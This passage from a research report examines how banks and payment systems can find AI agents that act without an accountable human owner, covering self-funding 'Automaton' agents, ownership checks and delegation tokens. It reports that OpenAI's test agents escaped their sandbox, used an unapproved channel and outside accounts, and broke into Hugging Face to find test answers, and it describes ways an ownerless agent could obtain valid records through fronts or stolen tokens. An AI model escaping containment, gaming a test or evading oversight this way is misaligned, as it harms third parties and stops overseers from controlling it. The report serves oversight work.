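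When someone starts an Automaton, it generates its own Ethereum wallet and follows a "genesis prompt", the first instruction from its creator. It then repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and checking the result. It can run programs, register web addresses and make payments. It switches to a cheaper model as its balance falls, and stops when the balance reaches zero. It can also edit most of its own code, or start a child with a separate wallet and a new prompt. In principle, the design includes all four steps that Qu and colleagues describe.

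The agents rent servers and models from Conway Cloud, which Wen also set up. Conway Cloud accepts stablecoins without requiring an account or an identity check, according to Christopher (2026) in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*. Most of the other parts already existed, and Conway connected them. Christopher noted at the time that nobody had verified whether Conway Cloud could deliver at any meaningful scale.

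The project's popularity is easier to document than its earnings. Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*, reports more than 18,000 registered agents within days. But registering an agent costs little. Automatons register on the Base blockchain under the ERC-8004 standard. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined that registry up to May 2026 and found that only 15 per cent of the agents on Base had a valid registration file and at least one live service. The top 1 per cent of wallets owned 54.9 per cent of the agents there. Xiong and colleagues did not study Automatons separately, and an agent can run without advertising a service, but the number of registrations clearly doesn't show how many agents are working.

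There is little evidence that Automatons covered their own costs. *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (TBPN Digest, 2026) summarises an interview in which Wen said that thousands of them were running but was vague about which ones made money. He said this was because a profitable agent, like a human trader, keeps its methods private. He also said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his credit cards. Some agents may have made a profit, but as a group they clearly depended on his money.

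A few agents have published figures on their own finances, which nobody seems to have checked. Fortune Cat, in *Surviving as an AI Agent*, reports a balance of about $7.61 after more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. The balance does not show whether the agent earned that money or its creator supplied it. Another agent, which is not an Automaton and ran on a budget of $30 a day, reports on its blog, samiopenlife, that it spent $2,370 over 79 days and earned $50.

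Payment data from the wider market point the same way. Automatons can use x402, a system for small automatic payments between programs. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over thirty days to early August 2026. They totalled $639,049 across 84,314 sellers, or about $7.60 each. If an agent costs a dollar an hour to run, that would keep it running for less than eight hours a month. A few sellers may earn far more than the average, and agents can earn money elsewhere, for instance by trading. But the typical seller earns far too little from x402 payments to cover an agent's costs.

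The publicity was valuable whether or not the agents earned anything. Nancy reports that enthusiasts launched a token called CONWAY, whose total value briefly passed $11 million and then fell sharply. Some of the token's trading fees were supposed to go to Wen.

People also remained involved at every stage. The setup program takes a creator's address and a genesis prompt. The creator can inspect every change the agent makes to itself and add money with a separate command. Wen wrote that he had bought more servers for Conway Cloud, and the best models available there came from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Any of these people or companies could probably have stopped an Automaton or made it much less capable.

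Even so, not every Automaton is accountable. If its creator supplied only a wallet address and paid in stablecoins, even Conway Cloud might not know who they were. An investigator could get the agent shut down without learning who launched it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to the project for a related reason. ForkLog reports that he warned against "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs", which gives people less chance to notice and correct what an AI does.

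### An incident with an owner who did not know

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company could reconstruct thousands of the agents' actions, but it did not know which model had produced them.

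Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) later described what the models did as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

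People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on June 27, but the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant the agents' communication was. After another alert on July 19, OpenAI began to stop the tests. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and later locked away the main model involved.

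The intruder at Hugging Face was an agent with one of the best-known owners in the industry, though as far as Hugging Face could tell, it might have had no owner at all. The owner's staff had authorised the test and could end it. Anyone applying the three-part test would have found accountable people throughout. For weeks, those people did not stop their agents because they did not understand what the agents were doing.

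The incident involved data, not money, but it also shows that an agent does not need its own account. OpenAI found that its models had used four accounts on four other online services, including one as a relay and another to store data. If an agent used somebody's payment account in this way, a check on the named owner would find a real customer with a genuine history, who did not know the agent existed.

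### Rogue agents and sovereign agents

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, uses this incident to distinguish rogue agents from sovereign ones. The OpenAI agents were rogue because they broke into other systems without any human's knowledge or approval, but they were not sovereign because they still ran on OpenAI's computers, where someone could have shut them down. They did not copy their weights, the numbers that make up a model, or try to obtain other computers.

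A sovereign agent, in Ball's sense, pays for its own computing and has no single place where a human can switch it off. By that standard, an Automaton that rents a model from Anthropic or OpenAI is not sovereign, even if it earns a profit, because the company can cut it off. An agent that runs its own copy of a freely downloadable model across several hosting companies would come much closer.

A sovereign agent need not be rogue. The masterless poster seller, for example, might deliver every poster and never break a law. Ball opposes banning such agents because he thinks a ban would push them towards crime. He would rather give them identifiers that show they have no owner. *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (Morrison, 2026) sets out a draft technical scheme for registering them. Ball considers sovereign agents inevitable and reports that some people, a few of them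 wealthy, have told him they intend to release such agents on purpose. His forecast is a judgement, but deliberate release would produce accounts without a principal even if every AI company kept its own models contained.

A search for missing principals is well suited to finding sovereign agents, whether they behave well or badly, but it would miss a rogue agent whose owner is real. The poster shop's agent could rent servers for its own ends while its owner passed every check on her identity and her right to the account. She authorised the software, can still switch it off, and receives the shop's profits. The OpenAI incident was a real case of this type, whereas Qu and colleagues knew of no fully self-sovereign agent in April 2026.

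Calling the owner might not expose the problem either. If Hugging Face had known to call OpenAI on June 27, the person who answered might have said, and believed, that a routine test was running. An owner asked only whether the account is theirs would honestly say yes, so to catch an agent like this, an investigator has to ask about particular payments and check the answers against what the agent bought.

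## Checking that the named owner exists and owns the account

An investigator can question an account's owner only if that owner exists. Banks must check this when they open an account, through customer due diligence, which means checking who the customer is and who ultimately owns or controls the customer. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the global standards for these checks. Countries turn the standards into law with small differences, which can affect whom the bank records as the owner.

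### The steps of customer due diligence

When the customer is a company, the bank works through five steps:

1. It identifies the customer by collecting the company's registered name, number and address.
2. It verifies those details against something the customer did not write. The standard, as FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* quotes it, calls for "reliable documents, data or information from independent sources".
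3. It traces ownership through any companies in between until it reaches natural persons.
4. It looks for anyone who controls the company by other means, such as a right to appoint the directors.
5. If it still has nobody, it records the senior manager.

A person who opens an account in her own name mostly goes through the first two steps, with a passport in place of the company papers. But FATF's definition of a beneficial owner also covers anyone on whose behalf a customer makes a transaction. By that definition, the stranger for whom the student forwards money is a beneficial owner, but the form doesn't name him. The bank will rarely learn about him at this stage unless she mentions him.

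American banks must also find out what an account is for and keep monitoring it, according to *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, guidance from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). An investigator can then compare later payments with the stated purpose. If the poster shop's file describes a business that sells posters, heavy spending on rented graphics processors is a reason to call the shop.

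FATF lets each country choose how large a stake makes someone a beneficial owner, up to a maximum of 25 per cent. Most choose the maximum, but they differ on whether a stake of exactly 25 per cent counts. FinCEN requires banks to identify every individual who owns 25 per cent or more of a company, plus one individual who controls it. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) also gives the EU threshold as at least 25 per cent. In the UK the stake has to be more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, according to *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) from Companies House, the UK's company registrar. PSC is roughly its name for a beneficial owner. If four partners each own exactly a quarter of a business, an American bank has to identify all four, but the UK register would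 list none of them on the basis of their shares.

### Working out an indirect stake

Many owners hold their stake through another company. The usual way to calculate an owner's total stake is to multiply the percentages along each chain of companies and then add the results.

Take a woman who owns 40 per cent of a holding company, which in turn owns 50 per cent of the customer:

0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

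Her stake is 20 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the bank need not record her as an owner. If she also held 6 per cent of the customer directly, her total would be 26 per cent and the bank would have to record her. It would also have to record a person who owned the other 60 per cent of the holding company, because that person's stake in the customer would be 0.60 × 0.50, or 30 per cent.

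Multiplying the stakes gives a person's share of the profits, which can be a poor guide to their power. A man might own 51 per cent of one company, which owns 51 per cent of a second, which owns 51 per cent of the customer. His stake is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13 per cent, yet he can outvote everyone else at every level. UK company law treats a company's majority owner as holding everything that company holds, so he would count as a 51 per cent owner. Under the same rule, the woman with 40 per cent of the holding company would count as having no indirect stake.

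Under rules that multiply ownership percentages along a chain of companies, a person who controls the account holder can fall below the ownership threshold, so the bank has to look for control by other means. Companies House gives the example of a relative who no longer runs the family firm but still approves its major financial decisions. Ownership percentages would not reveal her control, so the bank has to ask about it and rely on a truthful answer.

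### When nobody qualifies

Suppose five friends each own 20 per cent of a bakery. None reaches 25 per cent, they have no agreement to vote together, and nobody else controls the business. Under FATF's standards, the bank then records the bakery's senior manager.

Naming the manager does not make the manager the owner. According to a FATF note reproduced in Tax Justice Network's *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022), it "does not amend or supersede the definition of who the beneficial owner is". The fallback only tells a bank how to finish its paperwork when it cannot identify an owner. But if the bank's form has one box for the beneficial owner and the manager's name goes into it, the bakery looks like a company with a known owner in the bank's database.

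When a company's owner cannot be identified, the fallback is to record its manager as the owner. A company whose shares lead through several countries to an entity nobody can trace, and whose manager took the job from an online advertisement, may therefore have a file identical to that of a company with an accountable manager. A search for blank owner fields would find neither company, because both files name a manager.

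A bank can avoid much of this by recording whether it named each person because of ownership, because of control or as the fallback. An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 will similarly require a company that finds no beneficial owner to say so, justify it and list its senior managers separately. A UK company in the bakery's position already files a statement that it has no person with significant control. Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, proposes going further by identifying at least the 20 largest shareholders or controllers. For the bakery, that would mean naming all five friends.

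Even so, the fallback is not a bad sign in itself. The bakery's manager owns nothing, but she passes the three-part test for an accountable human because she is real, can stop a payment, and will answer the phone. An investigator needs to find out whether a manager named in this way actually manages anything, and a few questions about last month's largest payments would usually show it.

### A company with no human member

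Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that a company can exist without any human beings above it, contrary to the assumption behind due diligence. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a common American business form whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement.

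In Bayern's argument, a person forms an LLC with herself as the only member. The operating agreement commits the company to act on the decisions of a piece of software. She then withdraws, leaving a company that can own property and sign contracts but has no member.

Under the model statute that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But Bayern argues that an operating agreement can override this limit, because it is not on the statute's list of provisions that an agreement cannot change. He has also suggested that two LLCs could own each other, so that each formally has a member.

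Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), replies that Bayern misreads the statutes, which were written on the assumption that a company has members, and doubts that courts would accept Bayern's reading. Lynn LoPucki accepts it in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and thinks that software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries. This alarms LoPucki, partly because governments do not know who controls the companies they register and so could not tell which ones have no human in charge. No court appears to have settled the matter.

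Scherer has the stronger argument about how a judge would probably rule, but the question may never reach a court, and a company can operate for years before anyone challenges its legal existence. The practical obstacle comes earlier, because American banks must name an individual who controls the company, and a company run by software has nobody who could truthfully sign as that individual. A hired manager who signs is an accountable human if she really can stop the payments, but only a front if she merely lends her name. In either case the bank sees a company with a manager and no large owner, much like the bakery.

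### What happened when researchers asked for anonymous companies

The best evidence on whether anyone applies these rules comes from *Global Shell Games* (2012), an experiment by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that form companies for clients. International standards required these firms to identify their clients. The researchers randomly varied the emails, so that some seemed to come from a low-risk customer and others suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

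In 48 per cent of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it did not ask for any identity document at all. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the international rules in the email made no difference, but firms asked for certified documents much less often when they were offered extra pay for confidentiality.

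The experiment measured what firms wrote in an email. A firm that asked for nothing at first might have asked for a passport before completing the sale, so the true failure rate could be lower. It could also be higher, since a firm that asks for a passport scan may never check whether the passport is genuine. The emails are also more than a decade old. Even so, a formation agent's assurance that it knows its client should carry little weight unless the agent can produce the documents.

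*Banking Bad?*, a later study by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, took the same approach to banks. They set up companies with different levels of apparent risk and asked banks around the world to open accounts for them. The banks' responses varied little with the risk, even though FATF's standards rely on banks to look harder at customers who seem riskier.

Registers also contain errors. In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness analysed the UK's company ownership data and found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two, and five people who between them controlled more than 6,000 companies. Many of the infants were presumably adults who had typed the wrong year. Companies House published what companies filed, and at that time had little power to question it.

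The UK has since started to verify identities, and found more mistakes in the first year. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and 12 million verified appointments. That is a rate of about 0.6 per cent, although one person may hold several appointments and it is unclear how many corrections were trivial. Companies House also found 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. These are more worrying than misspelt names, because nobody can hold an owner accountable without being able to find them.

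### Invented people, nominees and money mules

A check on identity documents should catch an owner who does not exist, but FATF describes how criminals in one country got around it with "hybrid" identities, which combined details from stolen documents with their own. They used these identities to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. A hybrid is harder to catch than a wholly invented person because some of its details are real. For example, a database will confirm a document number that belongs to a real citizen.

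Banks have responded with stronger liveness checks, which test whether a living person is in front of the camera, and with software that looks for signs of AI-generated images. FATF calls this an arms race and warns that detection methods can quickly become obsolete. Its report gives cases but no error rates, so a bank can't use it to work out how much to trust a passed video check.

One of its cases suggests a more reliable approach, which is to ask for something new and compare the answer with existing files. A forger who has prepared for the passport check may not have prepared for this. A financial institution noticed strange payments by a company and asked for photographs of the premises. It caught the company when its software found that the background of the shopfront closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer.

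Identity checks are much less effective against a nominee, a person who lends their name as owner or director while someone else makes the decisions, because the nominee's passport is genuine and their face matches it. Many nominees are lawful. Brokers hold shares in their own names for millions of investors, and professional firms supply directors to companies that need a local one. FATF's standards therefore aim to make nominees disclose their status and say whom they act for. Disclosure gives the investigator another person to look for, but if the nominee conceals their status, the file appears complete.

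Banks call someone like the student a money mule. FATF sketches a scheme in which an AI agent recruits and manages mules and moves millions of dollars a month through hundreds of their accounts. Every mule could be a real customer with real documents. FATF's suggested warning signs include shared devices and quick withdrawals, which can expose any front, and an internet address that does not fit the customer's profile. These signs also have innocent explanations, such as a family with one tablet or a worker who spends her wages the day they arrive.

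The owner check is reasonably good at exposing invented people but poor at exposing real people who have no say over the account. An AI with money could pay such a person to be the named owner, so confirming that the owner exists is only modest reassurance to someone watching for an AI.

### Where the registers stand in late 2026

A bank needs an independent source to check what a customer has told it. When the customer is a company, that source is usually a government register of beneficial owners. By late 2026, the United States had largely given up on building one, the EU had restricted access to its registers, and the UK had kept its register public and begun checking the people listed on it.

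The Corporate Transparency Act created the American register by requiring most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all domestic companies. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the data it held on Americans. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they don't have to name their American owners. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* cautions that the matter may not be settled for domestic companies.

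A separate rule still requires American banks to ask corporate customers who owns them. But FinCEN relaxed that rule too in February 2026, so banks no longer have to ask again whenever a customer opens another account. TCM Bank's *FinCEN relaxes certain beneficial owner requirements* (2026) lists the occasions that remain: when the customer opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the old information, and when the bank's own risk procedures require it. If a company changes hands after opening its first account, the bank could keep relying on the previous owner's name. Congress had told FinCEN to propose a revision of the rule by January 2025, but DLA Piper (2026) noted in March that none had appeared. NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, a running list kept by an association of state credit union supervisors, shows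 none through September.

The EU told member states to create registers of company owners in 2015 and to open them to the public in 2018. In November 2022 its Court of Justice ruled that unrestricted access violated the owners' rights to privacy and data protection. Transparency International EU, which campaigned for open registers, counts at least eight countries that immediately closed theirs to the public. The court has since extended its reasoning. According to its press release *EU law does not require the disclosure of information relating to all* (2026), on a Latvian case decided in September, a country may not put shareholders' personal data online without conditions on access, such as having to show a legitimate interest.

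Access to beneficial ownership registers in the EU now generally depends on having a legitimate interest. The new rules presume this interest for journalists, campaign groups and academics who work on money laundering, and for people who may do business with the company concerned (Abbott Pugh, *Two months on*, 2026). Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put the detailed rules into law. In September, the European Commission sent formal letters to 18 that had not reported doing so in full. By 25 November, Austria had new rules in force and Greece had passed a law, but Abbott Pugh found no new step in eleven of the others. Practice also varies. When campaigners tested access in 14 EU countries in 2025, Ireland refused them (Transparency International Ireland, *TI tested access to beneficial ownership registers in 14 EU countries*, 2025).

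These restrictions fall on outsiders. Banks kept their access for due diligence, and authorities kept theirs too. A bank in Vienna can therefore look up the owner of an Austrian company within minutes, whereas a cloud provider in California that suspects a customer is an agent with no accountable human behind it may have to apply for access and justify its request. Even banks should expect some mismatches for administrative reasons. Boffa (2026) reports in *Firms may see leniency on discrepancy reports* that a new EU format for register entries will not apply to older entries at once, and that registers may be lenient with banks over the resulting discrepancies.

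In the UK, new directors have had to verify their identity since 18 November 2025, and existing directors and people with significant control had about a year to do the same. Companies House says about 90 per cent of live companies have complied, and it has begun to penalise the rest. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the first of its prosecutions in September.

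A missing verification will become stronger evidence against a named owner as more honest people verify, and the UK figures show how fast this can happen. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that, by the end of June 2026, only 42 per cent of PSCs had told Companies House that they had verified their identity. The other 58 per cent were presumably nearly all honest people in no hurry. Even if they included every PSC who was invented or a front, the likelihood ratio of "unverified" could have been at most 1/0.58, or about 1.7. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that, by 11 November, 88.1 per cent of companies had met the requirements then due. With 11.9 per cent left, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 8.4. The comparison is rough, because the first figure counts people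 and the second counts companies, but the direction is clear.

A completed verification still establishes that the person on the register exists, but not that the person owns the company or makes its decisions, because a nominee can verify her identity as easily as anyone else.

### What unverifiable ownership is worth as a sign

Transparency International EU cites a World Bank finding that 70 per cent of grand corruption cases involved anonymously owned companies. That figure is only half of a likelihood ratio. The other half is how often the same sign appears among everyone else, which depends heavily on what "unverifiable" means.

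Sometimes a bank checks the named owner and the check fails. The passport number belongs to somebody who died in 2009, the supposed shareholder has never heard of the company, or the parent company does not exist in the country where it is supposedly registered. In other cases the bank cannot do the check, because there is no register, the register is closed to it, or the customer has no documents. Many compliance systems could give the same label to accounts that failed the check and accounts that could not be checked.

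They should not. Take again a bank with 10,000,000 accounts, of which 100 have no principal. The shares in this table are assumed:

| Result of the ownership check | Among the 100 accounts without a principal | Among accounts with one | Likelihood ratio | Chance that such an account has no principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner checked and confirmed | 20% | 91.9% | about 0.2 | about 1 in 460,000 |
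| Nobody could check | 40% | 8% | 5 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Owner checked, and the check failed | 40% | 0.1% | 400 | about 1 in 250 |

At a bank where most customers use software, a failed check is far stronger evidence than an automation detector's result. It would leave about 10,000 accounts to review, which would take one analyst five or six months at five minutes each. If the bank gave the same label to failed checks and checks that could not be done, the ratio would drop to about 10 and the analyst would have roughly 810,000 accounts to review, or 37 years' work. Nearly all of the extra accounts would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

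Many of those cases involve lawful structures. A charity or a foundation has no owners. A listed company may have a hundred thousand owners, none holding as much as 5 per cent. A family trust can name grandchildren who have not been born as beneficiaries. The bakery is another such case, and so is almost any American company for anyone other than its bank, because there is no longer a federal register of owners to consult.

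The accounts that fail this check also include those of people without identity documents. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have some documents, but not the ones the check accepts. *Verify your identity for Companies House*, the UK government's page for directors and owners, lists a biometric passport, a UK photo driving licence and a few immigration documents as the options for verifying online. Refugees, homeless people and elderly people who neither drive nor travel are more likely than average to lack the accepted documents, and there is no reason to think they are more likely to be fronts for software.

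Cryptocurrency wallets are the extreme case, because nobody checks the identity of people who hold their own keys. Every wallet of this kind shows the sign, so the sign's likelihood ratio is 1. It therefore can't help identify a self-sovereign agent, which would most likely keep its money in such a wallet. Ownership can be checked only when the money reaches a business that must verify its customers' identities, such as an exchange.

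Banks can reduce the number of customers they cannot check by offering more than one way to verify identity. Companies House, for example, lets people who do not use its online service verify their identity through an authorised firm. A bank could accept a letter from an employer or a shelter, or meet the customer in a branch. Most honest customers who cannot produce a passport can provide some other proof, so a customer who uses none of several reasonable options gives the bank stronger reason for suspicion than one who only lacks a passport.

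## Checking that the owner authorised the software

Suppose the bank has checked the passport of the poster shop's owner and knows that the agent spending her money is a well-known product from a reputable company. The bank still doesn't know whether she authorised the agent. A former employee could have installed it, or a thief could have connected it to her card.

A delegation record supplies that link. It is a signed, checkable statement that a named principal authorised a particular agent to do particular things, much like a machine-readable power of attorney. Payment and technology companies have published several designs, which differ in how much they establish about the human behind the agent.

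### Following one purchase

The KYAPay drafts of July 2026 describe one such record in detail. Suppose the shop's agent wants pictures from an image library that charges one cent per download. The agent first needs a token from an issuer, a company that vouches for the owner and her agent. Agarwal and Jones (2026), in *KYAPay Token*, set out what the issuer writes into it:

| Part of the token | What it must contain | What it may add |
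|---|---|---|
| The person or organisation | An email address | A name, a phone number, whether anyone verified them, and who did |
| The platform (the company that runs the agent) | Nothing, since this part is optional | The company's name and contact details, and whether anyone verified it |
| The agent | A name, and the internet address that requested the token | The addresses from which the agent will connect |
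| The payment | The amount, the currency and how the money will move | The price per use and a maximum number of requests |

The token also lists the issuer, an expiry time and the one recipient that should accept it. The issuer signs the whole token with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a public key that the issuer publishes, and changing a single character of the token makes the check fail.

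For this purchase, the token might let the agent pay the image library up to $15 by card. The agent can't use it to spend more or to buy from another shop. But the token doesn't have to list which pictures the owner wants, so the library can't tell whether she would have approved of the agent's choices.

The agent attaches the token to its request. The library, or a security company working for it, then follows steps that Agarwal and colleagues lay down:

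1. It checks the signature against the issuer's public key.
2. It confirms that it trusts this issuer.
3. It confirms that the token names the library as recipient, has not expired, and comes from a live system and not a test.
4. If the token contains a key belonging to the agent, it confirms that the agent signed the request with that key.
5. It checks that the currency and price match its own.
6. It decides whether the issuer verified the person, the platform and the agent well enough for this purchase.

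Software can do all of these checks without contacting the issuer, so they add little delay. If the token is invalid, the library must treat the request as though it had no token.

The sixth step takes the most judgement. Agarwal and colleagues advise against combining the three identities into a single yes-or-no result, because an issuer may have checked each one differently. A site might accept an email address from an agent that is only browsing. For a payment, their sample policy requires that the person has shown an identity document, passed a biometric check and logged in with a hardware key, and that the platform has registered the agent. Keeping the identities separate also lets a site block one abusive customer or one faulty agent without blocking everyone who uses the same platform.

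One of Agarwal and Jones's sample tokens marks a person, Mary Jane Doe, as unverified and the platform as verified. A thoroughly checked company can therefore send an agent with a valid token for a person nobody has checked. Issuers may also start with an email check and do more only when a site requires it. Software can open an email account, so a token backed only by an email check might not name a real person.

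The agent presents the token to the seller, who must not pass it to anyone outside the transaction, so the shop's bank may never see it. A bank that wants to use delegation records would have to take part in the payment scheme or ask its customers for a record when they connect an agent. It could then compare the person named in the record with the owner in its own files. If the names differ, the bank could ask the owner whether the person is an employee who does the shop's purchasing or an intruder.

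### Tokens that anyone can present

KYAPay tokens are currently bearer tokens, so whoever holds one can use it. If a thief copies the poster shop's token, the thief's software can present it to the image library until it expires, and the library will see a valid signature and the owner's email address.

Tying a token to a key stops a thief who has copied only the token from using it. The agent generates a public key and a secret key, and the issuer writes the public key into the token. The agent then signs every request with the secret key, and the thief can't produce those signatures without it.

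Agarwal and colleagues plan to move towards key-bound tokens but have kept them optional, because signing every request takes computing time and any extra work for websites could slow adoption. For now, the drafts limit theft mainly by restricting each token to one recipient and giving it a short life. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tokens for sensitive actions last a few minutes. The sample tokens in the companion draft last 366 days. They are only illustrations, but developers often copy sample values, and a thief could use a token like that for up to a year.

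### What other schemes show about the human

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records the owner's instructions in more detail. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two signed "mandates". One shows the seller what the agent may buy, and the other shows the payment companies what it may pay. The owner approves the finished basket if she is present, or approves limits in advance if she will be away. When she has approved limits in advance, the agent later signs for a particular basket with its own key, and the seller checks that the basket fits those limits. A sample in AP2's *Agent Authorization* lets the agent buy one pair of gold trainers in one size from one shop, within an hour.

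AP2 treats the agent as "a potential attacker", so the screen where the owner gives her approval must run on ordinary, predictable code. This prevents a language model from approving its own purchases. AP2 also forbids an agent to use one advance approval for several purchases. But the agent itself has to follow that rule, and a misbehaving agent might use the same approval at two shops unless a payment company noticed.

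Someone still has to vouch that a human looked at the screen, and AP2 allows two ways to do this. In one, the owner signs with a digital credential, such as a payment card on her phone, and the credential's issuer vouches for it. In the other, the company that provides the agent confirms that she consented. This is simpler to set up, but the seller then has only that company's confirmation as evidence of her consent.

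*Verifiable Intent (VI)* describes a draft format, which Mastercard developed with Google, for proving that an agent stayed within the limits a human set. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, says the format ties the user to a cryptographic key, often one protected by her device. The FIDO Alliance says the user must also complete a biometric step. A fingerprint on a phone shows that the phone's registered user approved, but the card issuer would usually have to supply her name.

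According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a merchant checks a signature to confirm that a Visa-approved agent sent the request and that nobody altered it. Forestell (2025), in *From bot to buyer*, lists "Who is the consumer behind the agent?" among the questions the protocol answers, but the basic signature doesn't identify the consumer. Further data can help the merchant recognise them.

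World, an identity company co-founded by Sam Altman, takes the opposite approach with AgentKit. A person whom World has verified as a unique human can lend that status to an agent. The agent can then prove that a real person stands behind it "without revealing who that person is", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, says the operator registers a cryptocurrency wallet once, and the agent then signs a short-lived proof with that wallet before each session. These later proofs show that the agent controls the wallet, but they don't show whether the person is still paying attention.

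| Scheme | What a valid record shows about the human | Who could probably supply a name |
|---|---|---|
| KYAPay | An issuer has linked the agent to at least an email address | The issuer |
| AP2 | Someone approved the purchase, or limits on it | The credential's issuer or the agent's provider |
| Verifiable Intent | The holder of a particular key approved the limits | The card issuer |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa approved the agent; other data may identify the shopper | The agent's provider, or a merchant that knows the shopper |
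| AgentKit | A unique real person registered the agent's wallet | Possibly nobody |

An accountable human must be both real and identified. AgentKit provides strong evidence that the person is real, which would stop someone from passing off a thousand agents as a thousand customers. By design, it does not help identify that person, so it would not help anyone contact them.

### Few agents carry a record yet

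Nobody appears to have published the share of agents that carry any of these records, but the available evidence suggests that it is small. *SoK*, a review of security in agent payments by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), found that AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026. According to PPC Land, Google released a new version of AP2 on 28 April and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance to develop as a common standard. Mastercard's format was still at version 0.1 when the company published the description of it. Agarwal and Jones mention "early production deployments" of KYAPay but give no numbers.

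Systems that let agents pay without a record of the owner's authorisation have a head start. Programs already make millions of x402 payments a month, and x402 does not require sellers to learn whom the payer is acting for. AgentKit can add proof that a human is behind an x402 payment, but only if the seller asks for it.

### What a valid record leaves open

A valid signature on a token shows that the issuer wrote it, but not whether the issuer checked anything carefully. Agarwal and colleagues expect many issuers and say that each site must keep its own list of those it trusts, because no common system exists for auditing issuers or removing bad ones. In *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, Ayers argues that even the strongest framework for agent identity fails without thorough checks on the human behind the agent. Ayers runs Socure, which sells such checks, but the drafts support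 the argument.

A record also can't show that the agent's computer is free of intruders. Malicious software there can sign any request with the agent's key, and the recipient can't distinguish those requests from real ones. Agarwal and colleagues call this risk "irreducible". Tying the token to a key doesn't remove it, because the intruder is using the right key.

Tokens are also difficult to cancel. Recipients can check a token without contacting the issuer, so they may not learn that the issuer has withdrawn its support. The drafts define no way to revoke a token. They rely on short lifetimes and, for important actions, a live check if the issuer offers one. If the poster shop's owner died the day after receiving a 366-day token, her agent could keep presenting it for a year.

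Even while the owner is alive, the token shows only that she authorised the agent when the issuer created the token. Hidden instructions on a web page could redirect the agent an hour later. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that sites require a fresh approval for high-value actions, but the drafts do not yet provide a standard way for a site to request one.

These gaps suggest several ways an agent without an accountable human could have a valid record. It could find an issuer that checks only email addresses, steal a bearer token, or keep using a record from an owner who has gone. It could also hire someone to act as its owner and pass a careful issuer's checks, in which case the record would name a real person who had consented.

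A record with narrow limits is still useful in these cases, because it restricts what the agent can do. An agent with permission to buy one pair of trainers can't use that permission to rent a server. The poster shop's agent probably has much broader authority, including for hosting, so its record would give weaker protection.

### When a missing record means something

An account without a delegation record is unremarkable if hardly any honest owners have one, but worth a phone call if nearly all of them do. The likelihood ratio shows how quickly a missing record becomes more suspicious as records become more common among honest owners.

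Consider only accounts that software operates. Let *r* be the share of accounts with a principal that carry a record, and suppose at first that no account without a principal can get one. The chance that an account without a principal lacks a record is then 1, and the chance that an account with a principal lacks one is 1 − *r*. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio for a missing record:

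likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − *r*)

The table applies this to the bank in the earlier example, which has 6,000,000 automated accounts, 100 of them with no principal. All the adoption rates are assumptions.

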